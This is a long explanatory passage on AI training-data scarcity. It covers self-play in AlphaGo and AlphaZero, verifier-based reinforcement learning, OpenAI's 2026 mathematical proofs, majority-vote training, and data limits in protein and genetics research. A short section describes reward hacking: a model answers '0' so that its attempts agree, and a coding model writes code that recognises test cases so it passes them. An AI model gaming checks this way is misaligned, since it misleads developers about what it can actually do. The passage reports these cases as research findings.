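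Search therefore takes the place of human experts in training the network. In the final version, the network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without search, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent wins about three games in four.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network played 29 million games over 40 days, then won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a similar program that had also used human data. As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of network to predict human moves. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The control remained better at predicting professionals' moves. The experiment supports Hinton's claim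 that imitation had become a limit.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They trained a separate network for each game and tested each one in 100-game matches.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
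|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | 60 wins, 40 losses |

A year later, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reported a longer test against Stockfish, in which the program won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six.

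AlphaZero had the exact rules of each game. It used them to work out the position after every move, tell when a game was over and decide who had won, so the result was never in doubt. Simulation was also fast, at 40 milliseconds for a chess move. DeepMind used 5,000 of its own chips to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the networks on those games.

Another reason Go needs no outside data is that its rules already determine the best move in every position. The program has those rules in full, so self-play only has to work out their consequences. History and medicine have no equivalent set of rules.

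### Reinforcement learning with a verifier

Mathematics and programming are the language-model tasks most like Go, because a computer can check many of the answers. In reinforcement learning with a verifier, the model writes many solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Suppose a model writes 16 solutions and four of them reach the right answer. The checker gives those four a score of 1 and the others 0, for an average of 0.25. In the method that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used, the strength of the push that each solution gives to training is

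advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

which comes to +1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, nothing separates them and the model learns nothing from that problem. The useful problems are the ones that a model solves some of the time, and as it improves, the developer has to find harder ones.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that developed this way. DeepSeek began with a pretrained model and gave it no human examples of worked reasoning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that all the scores came from simple rules, which rewarded answers that matched the known solution, code that ran correctly and reasoning in the required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages.

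To fix this, DeepSeek started again with thousands of examples of human-style, conversational reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Next it had the model write many answers, kept the best and combined them with non-reasoning examples to make a set of about 800,000. It trained the model on this set, then ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. So the model's own attempts replaced human reasoning as the main source of practice, but DeepSeek still needed other data to make the result usable.

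It also needed problems with known answers, which someone has to supply. *Absolute Zero* (2025) removes this requirement by having one model both set and solve the problems. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. For example, if the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the input 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3. This makes three kinds of exercise, in which the model predicts the output from the program and the input, finds an input that would give a certain output, or writes a program that fits several inputs and outputs.

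The system rejects any program that fails to run, is unsafe or gives different results on different runs. A program that picks a random number would fail the last test, since its exercise has no fixed answer. Running the programs ensures that the answers are right, but not that the exercises are worth doing. The "zero" in the title means that the system uses no exercises or answers from outside. The model had already been pretrained, so it still started from human text, like the initial fuel in Hinton's comparison with a breeder reactor.

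### Mathematical proofs in 2026

A proof assistant is a stricter verifier than a list of answers. Lean, the proof assistant OpenAI uses, is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company published an AI-generated disproof in May 2026 of a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This may be the Erdős result that Hinton mentioned at the Sana summit that month, though he spoke of a theorem.

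OpenAI then made three larger announcements. In August it released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions of all ten contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said its model spent 88 hours finding the solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results.

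| Release | Contents | Formal checking in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| August | 10 solutions | All 10 |
| September | Navier–Stokes, one case | Done, according to OpenAI |
| October | 722 manuscripts in 372 groups | About 42% of the main results |

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites OpenAI's repository for the 42 per cent figure. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative had said about half of the results were released without full verification, though that estimate may count something slightly different. Either way, readers have to check a large part of the collection themselves.

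OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable but also expects some serious errors. He is most concerned about the proofs without a Lean version.

The claimed results on famous problems include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important problem in the theory of computing, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Other mathematicians had not confirmed either when the article appeared. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each group of results answers one problem, it published results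 on roughly one in eleven. Sutherland wants it to publish the failures too. Certain questions are so obscure that some mathematicians suspect the model came up with them itself, as in *Absolute Zero*. Infobae says OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked about this.

A complete Lean proof guarantees that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original problem. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* quotes Hassabis calling the episode "embarrassing".

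The 2026 results still contradict the third premise of the shortage argument, at least for mathematics. A checked proof of an open problem is reliable text that no person had written, and a developer could train the next model on it. OpenAI said the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. But the proofs add up to very little text. The August release filled 249 pages for ten results. If the October manuscripts are about as long, at 25 pages each and 1,000 tokens a page, all 722 contain about 18 million tokens, or about a millionth of what Meta used for Llama 3. Proofs like these could make a model better at mathematics, but they won't replace the web as a source of training data.

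### Three beliefs that can't all be true

Hinton's proposal that a model learn from contradictions among its beliefs goes further than any of this, because it has no verifier. A mathematician describes such a contradiction in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). When asked about one of the most prominent October results, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol labelled it "a serious hallucination". Either the OpenAI model that wrote the proof or the one that rejected it must therefore be wrong.

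A smaller example shows what a model could learn from such a conflict. Suppose it believes that Venus is larger than Mars, that Mars is larger than Mercury, and that Mercury is larger than Venus. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. Reversing any one of them restores consistency:

- Reverse the claim about Mercury and Venus, and the order from largest to smallest is Venus, Mars, Mercury.
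- Reverse the claim about Venus and Mars, and it is Mars, Mercury, Venus.
- Reverse the claim about Mars and Mercury, and it is Mercury, Venus, Mars.

Only the first order is true, but a model doesn't have to choose at random, because it is more confident in some claims than in others. The table shows two models that start with different degrees of confidence. Each treats the three claims as independent, discards the combinations that can't occur, and recalculates its confidence.

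| Claim | True? | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venus is larger than Mars | Yes | 90% | 84% | 60% | 30% |
| Mars is larger than Mercury | Yes | 80% | 66% | 80% | 66% |
| Mercury is larger than Venus | No | 60% | 30% | 90% | 84% |

The calculation corrected Model A's false belief without any new data, so Hinton is right that this can happen. In Model B, the same calculation removed a true belief instead, because the false one was the model's strongest. The method works when a model's false beliefs are weaker than the beliefs they conflict with.

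A real model has far more than three relevant beliefs, which helps Hinton's case. If those beliefs include the planets' diameters and the strength of gravity on each, a mistake about Mercury will contradict many true statements, and the model will probably correct it. Errors are most likely to remain when they are consistent with each other, as in a popular myth that thousands of web pages repeat with the same supporting details.

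### Training on agreement

Researchers have tried several methods related to Hinton's idea. The closest is in Wen and colleagues' *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). A pretrained model first labels a set of examples, such as claims that may be true or false. If some labels contradict each other, the procedure keeps the consistent combination to which the model assigns the highest probability. It then splits the examples into groups, trains the model on all but one group, and uses the trained model to relabel the group left out. After several rounds of relabelling and resolving contradictions, it trains the model on the final labels, which don't contradict each other and can each be predicted by the model from the rest.

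*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which offers a theory of such methods, says that this one and several others, including debate between models, have matched training on correct answers. That is a striking success for learning without outside answers, but the methods still depend on human text. According to the paper, they favour the set of answers that is most probable given everything the model learned in pretraining, which includes what it learned from human text about which answers are plausible. The paper therefore calls the process semi-supervised. Training on coherence seems to bring out knowledge that the model had but didn't use reliably.

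Majority voting is simpler. The model answers the same question many times, the most common answer counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that gave it. The standard justification, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that if each attempt is independently right with a probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of attempts grows. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 68 per cent of the time with five votes, 85 per cent with 25 and about 98 per cent with 101. But if the model is right only 40 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, the majority of 101 votes is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

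*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching the majority of its own answers drives it towards its most likely answer until it gives that answer every time, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model faces 100 questions. On 60 of them, its most likely answer is right and has a probability of 55 per cent. On the other 40, its most likely answer is wrong, and the right one has a probability of 30 per cent. Its average score is 45 per cent. Enough of this training raises its score to 60 per cent, but the model then gets the other 40 questions wrong every time and no longer produces the right answers that might have corrected it.

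*TTRL* (2025) introduced this kind of training under the name test-time reinforcement learning. It reports that its models could exceed the accuracy of the original majority vote and came close to models trained on the true answers. In the example, exceeding the vote would mean scoring above 60 per cent, which is possible only if practice on some questions changes the answers to others. A model that becomes more careful with algebra on easy questions might then get a harder one right.

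The gains don't always last. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues use votes from the model as it changes during training, and expect training to help as long as the vote beats a single attempt. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites their work among the evidence that such training can collapse, and says it is still unsettled when the method works.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) shows one way that training on majority votes can fail. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose briefly, then fell almost to zero. In one case the model worked through a problem correctly but gave "0" as its final answer. If every attempt ends in 0, the attempts all agree, so each receives the full reward even though the answer is wrong.

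*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared several models over longer training, using either majority votes or the model's own confidence as the reward. Every model eventually failed except one that its developer had specialised in mathematics, which avoided failure only on mathematics and only with majority voting. On science questions, another model's reward rose sharply while its performance got worse.

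Better designs delay or soften the failure. *Co-rewarding* also asks each question in different words, which makes empty agreement harder and kept training stable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only when the agreement is strong, and otherwise only rules out unlikely answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes the model less when the vote is unreliable, and it matched or beat the best earlier method in 24 of 30 comparisons.

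Wang and colleagues also explain why no such refinement can be enough. A vote can be wrong because the model made too few attempts, which more attempts will fix, or because the model's most likely answer is wrong. They conclude that the second kind of error, which is also Model B's problem, generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. Hinton's reasoning model would compare different beliefs instead of repeated answers, so it has more chances to detect a mistake. But his statement that it needs no more external data holds only where its beliefs are already mostly true.

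### The era of experience

If consistency can't settle a question, a system can try something and see what happens. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue for this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. They expect AI to move from human-made data to data that systems generate by interacting with their surroundings, and to become superhuman as a result. Like Hinton, they start from the limits of human data and the success of the Go programs. But they want systems to correct themselves using the results of their actions, whereas in Hinton's account a model would find its errors by reasoning.

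In a post on the essay, the newsletter aicounsel denies that there is a data shortage, arguing that people create data "every waking moment". They do, but most of human life leaves no record that a developer can use. Gerard Sans, in *Entry #3*, accuses Silver and Sutton of dismissing profound difficulties. His criticism is stronger, because most of the world lacks the conditions that made Go easy.

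The most obvious difference between games and real-world tasks is speed. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours. If each attempt at a real-world task took one hour, a single system would need about 5,000 years to make as many attempts. Five thousand copies could do it in one year, but they would need 5,000 customers, machines or offices to practise on. Feedback on a business plan or a course takes months. Simulations are faster, but Sutton himself objects that they leave out most of the world.

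Developers also need environments in which models can practise. A good one needs a realistic task, a way to start again after a failure and a trustworthy score, and people usually have to build all of it. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI had too few practice tasks for a larger GPT-5. The most important tasks may be the hardest to turn into exercises. An OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks relevant to human-level AI "won't be easy to judge as correct or not" and would be more loosely specified.

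Where no exact score exists, a developer has to use a substitute, and a model in training will exploit any gap between that substitute and the real goal. The model that answered "0" exploited a score based on agreement. A programming model can exploit a weak set of tests by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. DeepSeek added scores from neural networks that predict people's preferences only in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, when the model's reasoning was well established.

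Hinton's point that a system learns little from each attempt can be measured in bits. A pass or fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the two outcomes are equally likely. If the chance of success is 1 per cent, the result carries 0.08 bits on average, and at one in a thousand it carries about 0.01. For human text, Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 corresponds to about 2.8 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens contain some 28,000 bits that the model didn't predict. A model that uses 10,000 tokens on one attempt gets at most one bit from the score. This comparison overstates text's advantage, because most of the 28,000 bits concern wording that nobody could have guessed.

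Silver and Sutton have a partial answer, because a system that acts receives more information than its score. An error message shows a programming model which line failed, and a customer may explain in a reply what was wrong with an offer. A developer who trains only on the final score discards that information. Learning to use it would make experience a much better source of data, although the feedback would not arrive any faster.

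### Does skill in mathematics carry over to other work?

Practice on checkable tasks would ease the data shortage much more if it also made a model better at work that nobody can check. The Go programs give little reason to expect this, since DeepMind had to train a new network for each game. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems often failed on even slightly modified versions of a task they had mastered.

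Language models start with much broader knowledge, so practice in one field has more to build on. *TTRL* suggests that skill carries over between similar problems. The evidence for wider transfer is weaker. Epoch AI found that the acceleration since reasoning models arrived is clearest in measures that draw on mathematics and programming. Some improvement elsewhere is likely, because working through a problem in steps and checking the result is useful in many jobs, but that benefit is hard to separate from the effects of better data and other training that the same models received.

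Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches new skills even within a field. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* cites evidence that it may mostly sharpen existing behaviour unless developers broaden what the model tries. This fits the way the method works, because training can only reinforce successes that the model produces. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, a batch of 16 has a 28 per cent chance of containing at least one success. Longer attempts can help, since a model that works for hours may reach solutions it would never find in minutes. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can go beyond anything in its human data, at least in mathematics, where a checker can confirm the result.

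DeepSeek didn't count on transfer when it built R1. The survey describes the step that added material unrelated to reasoning as "restoring general-purpose capabilities".

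## How does data shortage affect scientific research?

Most sciences depend on experiments, so they can't make their own data the way Go programs did. In *A data bottleneck is holding AI science back, says new Nobel winner* (MIT Technology Review, October 2024), the protein designer David Baker told the journalist Melissa Heikkilä that AI needs large amounts of high-quality data to be useful in science, and that few fields have such data. His own field is an exception because of the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that researchers have been adding to since the 1970s.

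Most sciences are short of data because nobody has collected enough of it, whereas the text shortage that Epoch AI forecasts would come from using up the existing supply.

### Why scientific data are scarce

Unlike existing web text, new scientific measurements require experiments. According to Mozilla's *community code and chemistry*, determining the structure of a single protein can take several years, and repeating the work behind the more than 200,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank would cost over $10 billion, or about $50,000 per structure.

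Data from different laboratories are also hard to combine. A language model can learn from any web page in English, but laboratories studying the same kind of cell may use different instruments and record different things. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, had to leave a model called scFoundation out of one test because the model accepts only data on exactly the genes in its pretraining data, and the test datasets lacked most of them.

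Data quality varies even in a well-run archive. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* that many entries in the Protein Data Bank fail even relaxed standards for reliably showing where a small molecule sits on a protein.

Many results never reach an archive. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for drugs against Mac1, a part of the virus that causes COVID-19. The team had determined the structures of about 1,000 molecules attached to Mac1 but had disclosed only a limited number in its papers on the best candidates. Of the 551 structures it had not disclosed, only 202 had full potency measurements, because many of the molecules did too badly in a first test to justify more work. Those 202 molecules were mostly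 weak, since the potent ones had already appeared in the papers.

Training a model on published results would therefore give it too many examples of success. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 molecules, finds that 20 attach to a protein, and publishes only those. A model that predicts that every molecule attaches would be right about all the published results but only 2 per cent of the molecules tested.

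### What AlphaFold had to learn from

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that earned Hassabis his Nobel Prize, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. EMBL's *machine learning discoveries honoured with 2024 nobel prize for physics* credits the life sciences' culture of open data sharing with making such tools possible. EMBL, a European biology laboratory, runs some of the shared databases itself.

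The Protein Data Bank is small compared with the datasets used to train language models. If the average structure contains 500 amino acids, 200,000 structures show the positions of about 100 million amino acids. Meta trained Llama 3 on 150,000 times as many tokens. But the archive's data matched AlphaFold's task exactly, because each entry paired a sequence with its measured shape.

AlphaFold also learned from protein sequences, which cost far less to determine than structures. Biologists have sequenced billions of proteins. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. Suppose the 20th and 90th amino acids touch when the chain folds. If a mutation makes one larger, the protein may fold badly unless the other becomes smaller. Across many species, the two therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they touch in the folded protein even though they are far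 apart in the chain.

Škrinjar and colleagues say these evolutionary clues helped AlphaFold 2 predict the structures of difficult proteins that had no similar structure in the archive. It does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack related proteins to compare them with.

DeepMind then supplemented the measured data with predicted structures. Its researchers reported in 2021 that they trained a first version of AlphaFold 2, used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, and kept the confident predictions. They trained the final version on a mixture of these and the measured structures. This filtered synthetic data still depended on the archive, because the first version had to be trained on measured structures before it could make confident predictions.

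Physics helps too, because a protein tends to settle into a low-energy shape. Baker's group relied on this in the 1990s when it developed Rosetta, a program that assembles fragments of known structures into new low-energy shapes. According to Physics Today's *chemistry nobel honors protein design and modeling*, the group used Rosetta to create Top7, a large protein whose sequence and structure differed significantly from those in the databases.

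AlphaFold's success has limits even among proteins. Some proteins switch between shapes, and the science writer Ball (2024) reports a study in which AlphaFold seemed to predict these shapes more from structures memorized in training than by working out which shapes have low energy.

### Drugs unlike those in the training data

Many drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein, usually in a pocket on its surface. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. They can learn from structures in the Protein Data Bank that include such molecules, but evolutionary data contains no information about a molecule that chemists have invented.

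Škrinjar and colleagues tested how well these models perform on unfamiliar structures. They collected 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, and scored how closely each resembled its nearest match in the training data. A structure scored high only if the training data contained a similar molecule in a similar position in a similar pocket. They counted a prediction as successful if it put the molecule within about 2 ångströms of its true position (an ångström is roughly the size of an atom) and got most of its distances to the protein right.

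*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and three other models all did worse as the cases became less familiar. On the least familiar cases, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 28.9 per cent of the time, and the other three models between 15.6 and 27.8 per cent. This comparison covered only 90 molecules, so each figure is uncertain by seven to nine percentage points.

The unfamiliar cases don't seem to be inherently harder. Škrinjar and colleagues tested a docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a molecule into a protein's pocket. When they gave it the protein's correct shape, it did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Researchers looking for a new drug wouldn't have that shape, but the result suggests that AlphaFold 3 had difficulty with the unfamiliar cases because its training data contained nothing like them. Škrinjar and colleagues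 also tried simply placing each new molecule in the position of the most similar one in the training data. On familiar cases, this came close to AlphaFold 3's success rate, at least when they judged only the molecule's position.

Scarce data are part of the explanation. The models did better on molecules with more than 100 close relatives in the training data, such as variants of the building blocks of DNA, and most drug-like molecules have far fewer. But Boltz-2's developers trained it on over 25,000 more archive entries than its predecessor, Boltz-1, and although this made more of the test cases familiar, Boltz-2 did no better on those that were still unfamiliar. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* found something similar for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on cases that overlapped with its training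 data but lost that lead on independent ones.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the field needs more varied data and better model designs. The lack of variety matters most for new medicines. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* points out that training data are sparse for the proteins that interest drug developers most, those that no drug yet targets.

Kim and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tested three co-folding models on their unpublished Mac1 molecules. Of the 551 structures, 489 were clear enough to judge the predictions against. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 per cent of the molecules correctly, and Boltz-2 placed 53 per cent. A docking program placed 40 per cent. AlphaFold 3 did about as well on molecules unlike any in its training data as on familiar ones.

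However, the test used new molecules but not a new protein. The molecules all attach to the same part of one protein, and up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were in public databases before the models' training cutoffs. AlphaFold 3 also did badly when a molecule changed the protein's shape. It predicted one kind of change in 4 of 19 cases and a larger kind in none of 20.

*MIRAGE* (2026) supports the idea that a familiar protein matters more than a familiar molecule. It examined predictions of how strongly molecules attach to proteins, and found that accuracy depended on how well the training data covered the protein's family, but not on whether the data included similar molecules. This fits the Mac1 results better than those of Škrinjar and colleagues, whose models usually found the right pocket and then put the molecule in the wrong position. The models may depend on one kind of familiarity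 to predict a molecule's position and another to predict how strongly it attaches.

*What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026) criticises how the 2,600-case test measures memorisation. The test compares the true structures, but not the models' predictions, with the training data, so its similarity score wouldn't reveal whether a model had wrongly copied a position it saw in training. The test is therefore good evidence that the models do worse on unfamiliar cases, but weaker evidence that copying is the cause.

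Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, claims to have overcome much of the problem. It says its system IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least familiar cases in the same test. The blogger Dubach reports success rates of 50 per cent for IsoDDE and roughly 23 per cent for AlphaFold 3.

IsoDDE is proprietary, according to Clinical Laboratory International, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its improvement came from better methods or additional data. If better methods were responsible, then AlphaFold 3 did not extract all the useful information in the public archive, and the data shortage is less severe than it looked. Even so, IsoDDE still gets half of the unfamiliar cases wrong.

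### Many cells but few experiments

In genetics, researchers have plenty of data, but most of it isn't the kind they need to answer their question. Biologists have measured gene activity in many millions of single cells. Several groups have pretrained large models on these measurements, hoping to predict what happens to a cell when a scientist turns a gene up or down (a perturbation).

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues compared five of these large models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple formulas. In one test, they used an experiment in which scientists had turned up 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models learned from all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the results for the other half. The competing formula just added up the separate effects:

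change from A and B together = change from A + change from B

The changes are expressed as logarithms, so if turning up gene A doubles the activity of another gene and turning up gene B triples it, the formula predicts that doing both will raise it sixfold. Every model made substantially larger errors than this formula, which used no data on gene pairs.

The formula can't predict interactions, in which two genes together have an effect that their separate effects don't suggest. A model that could predict them would be valuable, because testing every pair is impossible. The experiment measured 19,264 genes, which make about 186 million pairs, and it tested 124 of them, or one in every 1.5 million. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 interactions in the data, but no model predicted them better than a baseline that assumes making genes more active changes nothing.

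In another test, the models had to predict the effect of altering a gene that had not been altered in the training data. None of them consistently did better than simply predicting, for every gene, the average result of all the alterations in the training data.

The only approach that did consistently better was a simple linear model first trained on perturbation data from a different type of cell. Pretraining on a far larger amount of data from undisturbed cells helped only slightly, so for this question the type of data mattered more than the amount.

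Data of the right kind are scarce. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the models in the comparison, used two datasets, one with 1,543 perturbations and the other with 1,092. Each dataset covered more than 170,000 cells, or over 100 per perturbation. But cells with the same perturbation mostly repeat the same experiment, so the number of cells greatly overstates how many different examples a model can learn from.

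The developers of GEARS had reported that it outperformed the alternatives, including a baseline that predicts no change. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues suggest that some of these comparisons may have been too easy. Their own test was also limited, covering only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

Other teams have reached similar conclusions. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), at the drug company Pfizer, found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* tested three models on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* (2026) reported a similar result for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment already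 tested on other groups.

However, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, concludes that "the jury is still out". It agrees that many tests have favoured the simple formulas, but points to newer tests that use measures on which the large models do better.

### Do scientists follow the data?

If AI works best where data are plentiful, scientists who want to use it have a reason to choose those topics. In a 2026 Nature paper, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. Compared with experts' labels, the model scored 0.875,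 where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and included no others.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't, and they became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) warns that the prospect of such visibility could lead researchers to pick topics because they can use AI on them rather than because the topics matter.

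To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers from a discipline at random, found the centre of their points, and measured how far away the most distant paper was:

knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper and the centre

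They did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. The table shows the result alongside their other main comparisons.

| Measure | AI papers compared with other papers |
|---|---|
| Range of topics (knowledge extent) | 4.63% smaller |
| Range of the papers that cite a single paper | 3.46% larger |
| How often papers that cite the same work cite one another | 22% less |
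| Inequality of citations (0 is equal, 1 is most unequal) | 0.754, compared with 0.690 |

AI papers covered a smaller range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 subfields. The papers that cite a given AI paper cover a slightly wider range than usual, so narrow follow-up work isn't the cause. Hao and colleagues describe many researchers working on the same popular problems and paying little attention to one another's work. For example, when ten papers cite the same work, there are 45 possible citations among them, and fewer of those occur if the original work used AI.

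The researchers then looked for what might explain where scientists use AI. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders had almost no connection with AI use, but data availability seemed to be a major factor. The researchers worry most about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, such as the beginning of life, for which data are necessarily limited.

Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, not science before AI with science after it, so their finding doesn't show that AI "shrinks" the range of topics across science, as they say it does. AI papers make up less than 1 per cent of the total, so science as a whole could be as broad as ever. The headline figure of 4.63 per cent is a difference in distance, not the share of topics that scientists have abandoned. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the difference, because the model may place two abstracts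 that mention neural networks close together even if one is about earthquakes and the other about tumours.

An observational study also can't show what scientists would have done without AI. Those who adopt it may be more ambitious or better funded, and might have published more anyway. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Available data plausibly attract AI, since nobody can train a model on measurements that don't exist, but it is much harder to show that a biologist who used AI on a large dataset would otherwise have studied something obscure.

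*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI is more novel on average and more cited, although the benefit depends on how researchers adopt AI. Research can be more novel and still cover a narrower range of topics. If 50 laboratories each apply a different new method to the Protein Data Bank, every paper may combine ideas in a new way even though all 50 study the same subject.

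The effect may also change as AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence from particular fields that AI can direct attention to less explored areas. It also describes a theory by Gans in which AI of limited or moderate ability makes it easier to work on well-understood subjects and so encourages small advances there, while only very capable AI makes it worthwhile for scientists to explore further. Most of the period that Hao and colleagues studied came before today's language models, so their results are weak evidence of what more capable systems will do.

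*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) offers some early evidence that the use of language models widened the range of medical research at first but eventually narrowed it. The field's focus also shifted, plausibly towards topics with more data, even though scientists can use a chatbot without having a dataset of their own.

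## Can science produce the data it lacks?

Scientists can sometimes calculate data instead of measuring them. A Go program can produce games freely because the rules are exact and quick to apply. Chemists know the equations that govern electrons, so a computer could in principle produce data about molecules just as freely, but the equations take far too long to solve exactly for all but the smallest molecules. Chemists therefore use approximations, most often density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a molecule's energy from how its electrons are spread out.

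### Calculated molecules

*The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi et al., 2025) describes more than 140 million density functional theory (DFT) calculations released by Meta, covering 83 elements and arrangements of up to 350 atoms. Earlier collections held at most about 10 million calculations, mostly on uncharged organic molecules with fewer than 50 atoms. The new dataset took billions of processor-hours because the computing time for DFT rises with roughly the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with seven times as many electrons takes about 343 times as long.

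To get data useful for drug design, the researchers took measured structures from the Protein Data Bank and cut out the pocket around each small molecule. They added the missing hydrogen atoms and moved the atoms into new positions using a simulation that needs less computation than DFT. They then used DFT to calculate the energy of each arrangement and the force on every atom. For 350 atoms, that is one energy and 1,050 force values, since each force has three components. A neural network learns to predict these numbers from the positions of the atoms, and can then replace DFT using a small fraction of the computation.

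A network trained only on stable molecules would learn little about chemical reactions. So the researchers also simulated reactions, pushing together atoms that were about to bond and pulling apart those whose bonds were breaking, and sampled the arrangements of atoms along the way.

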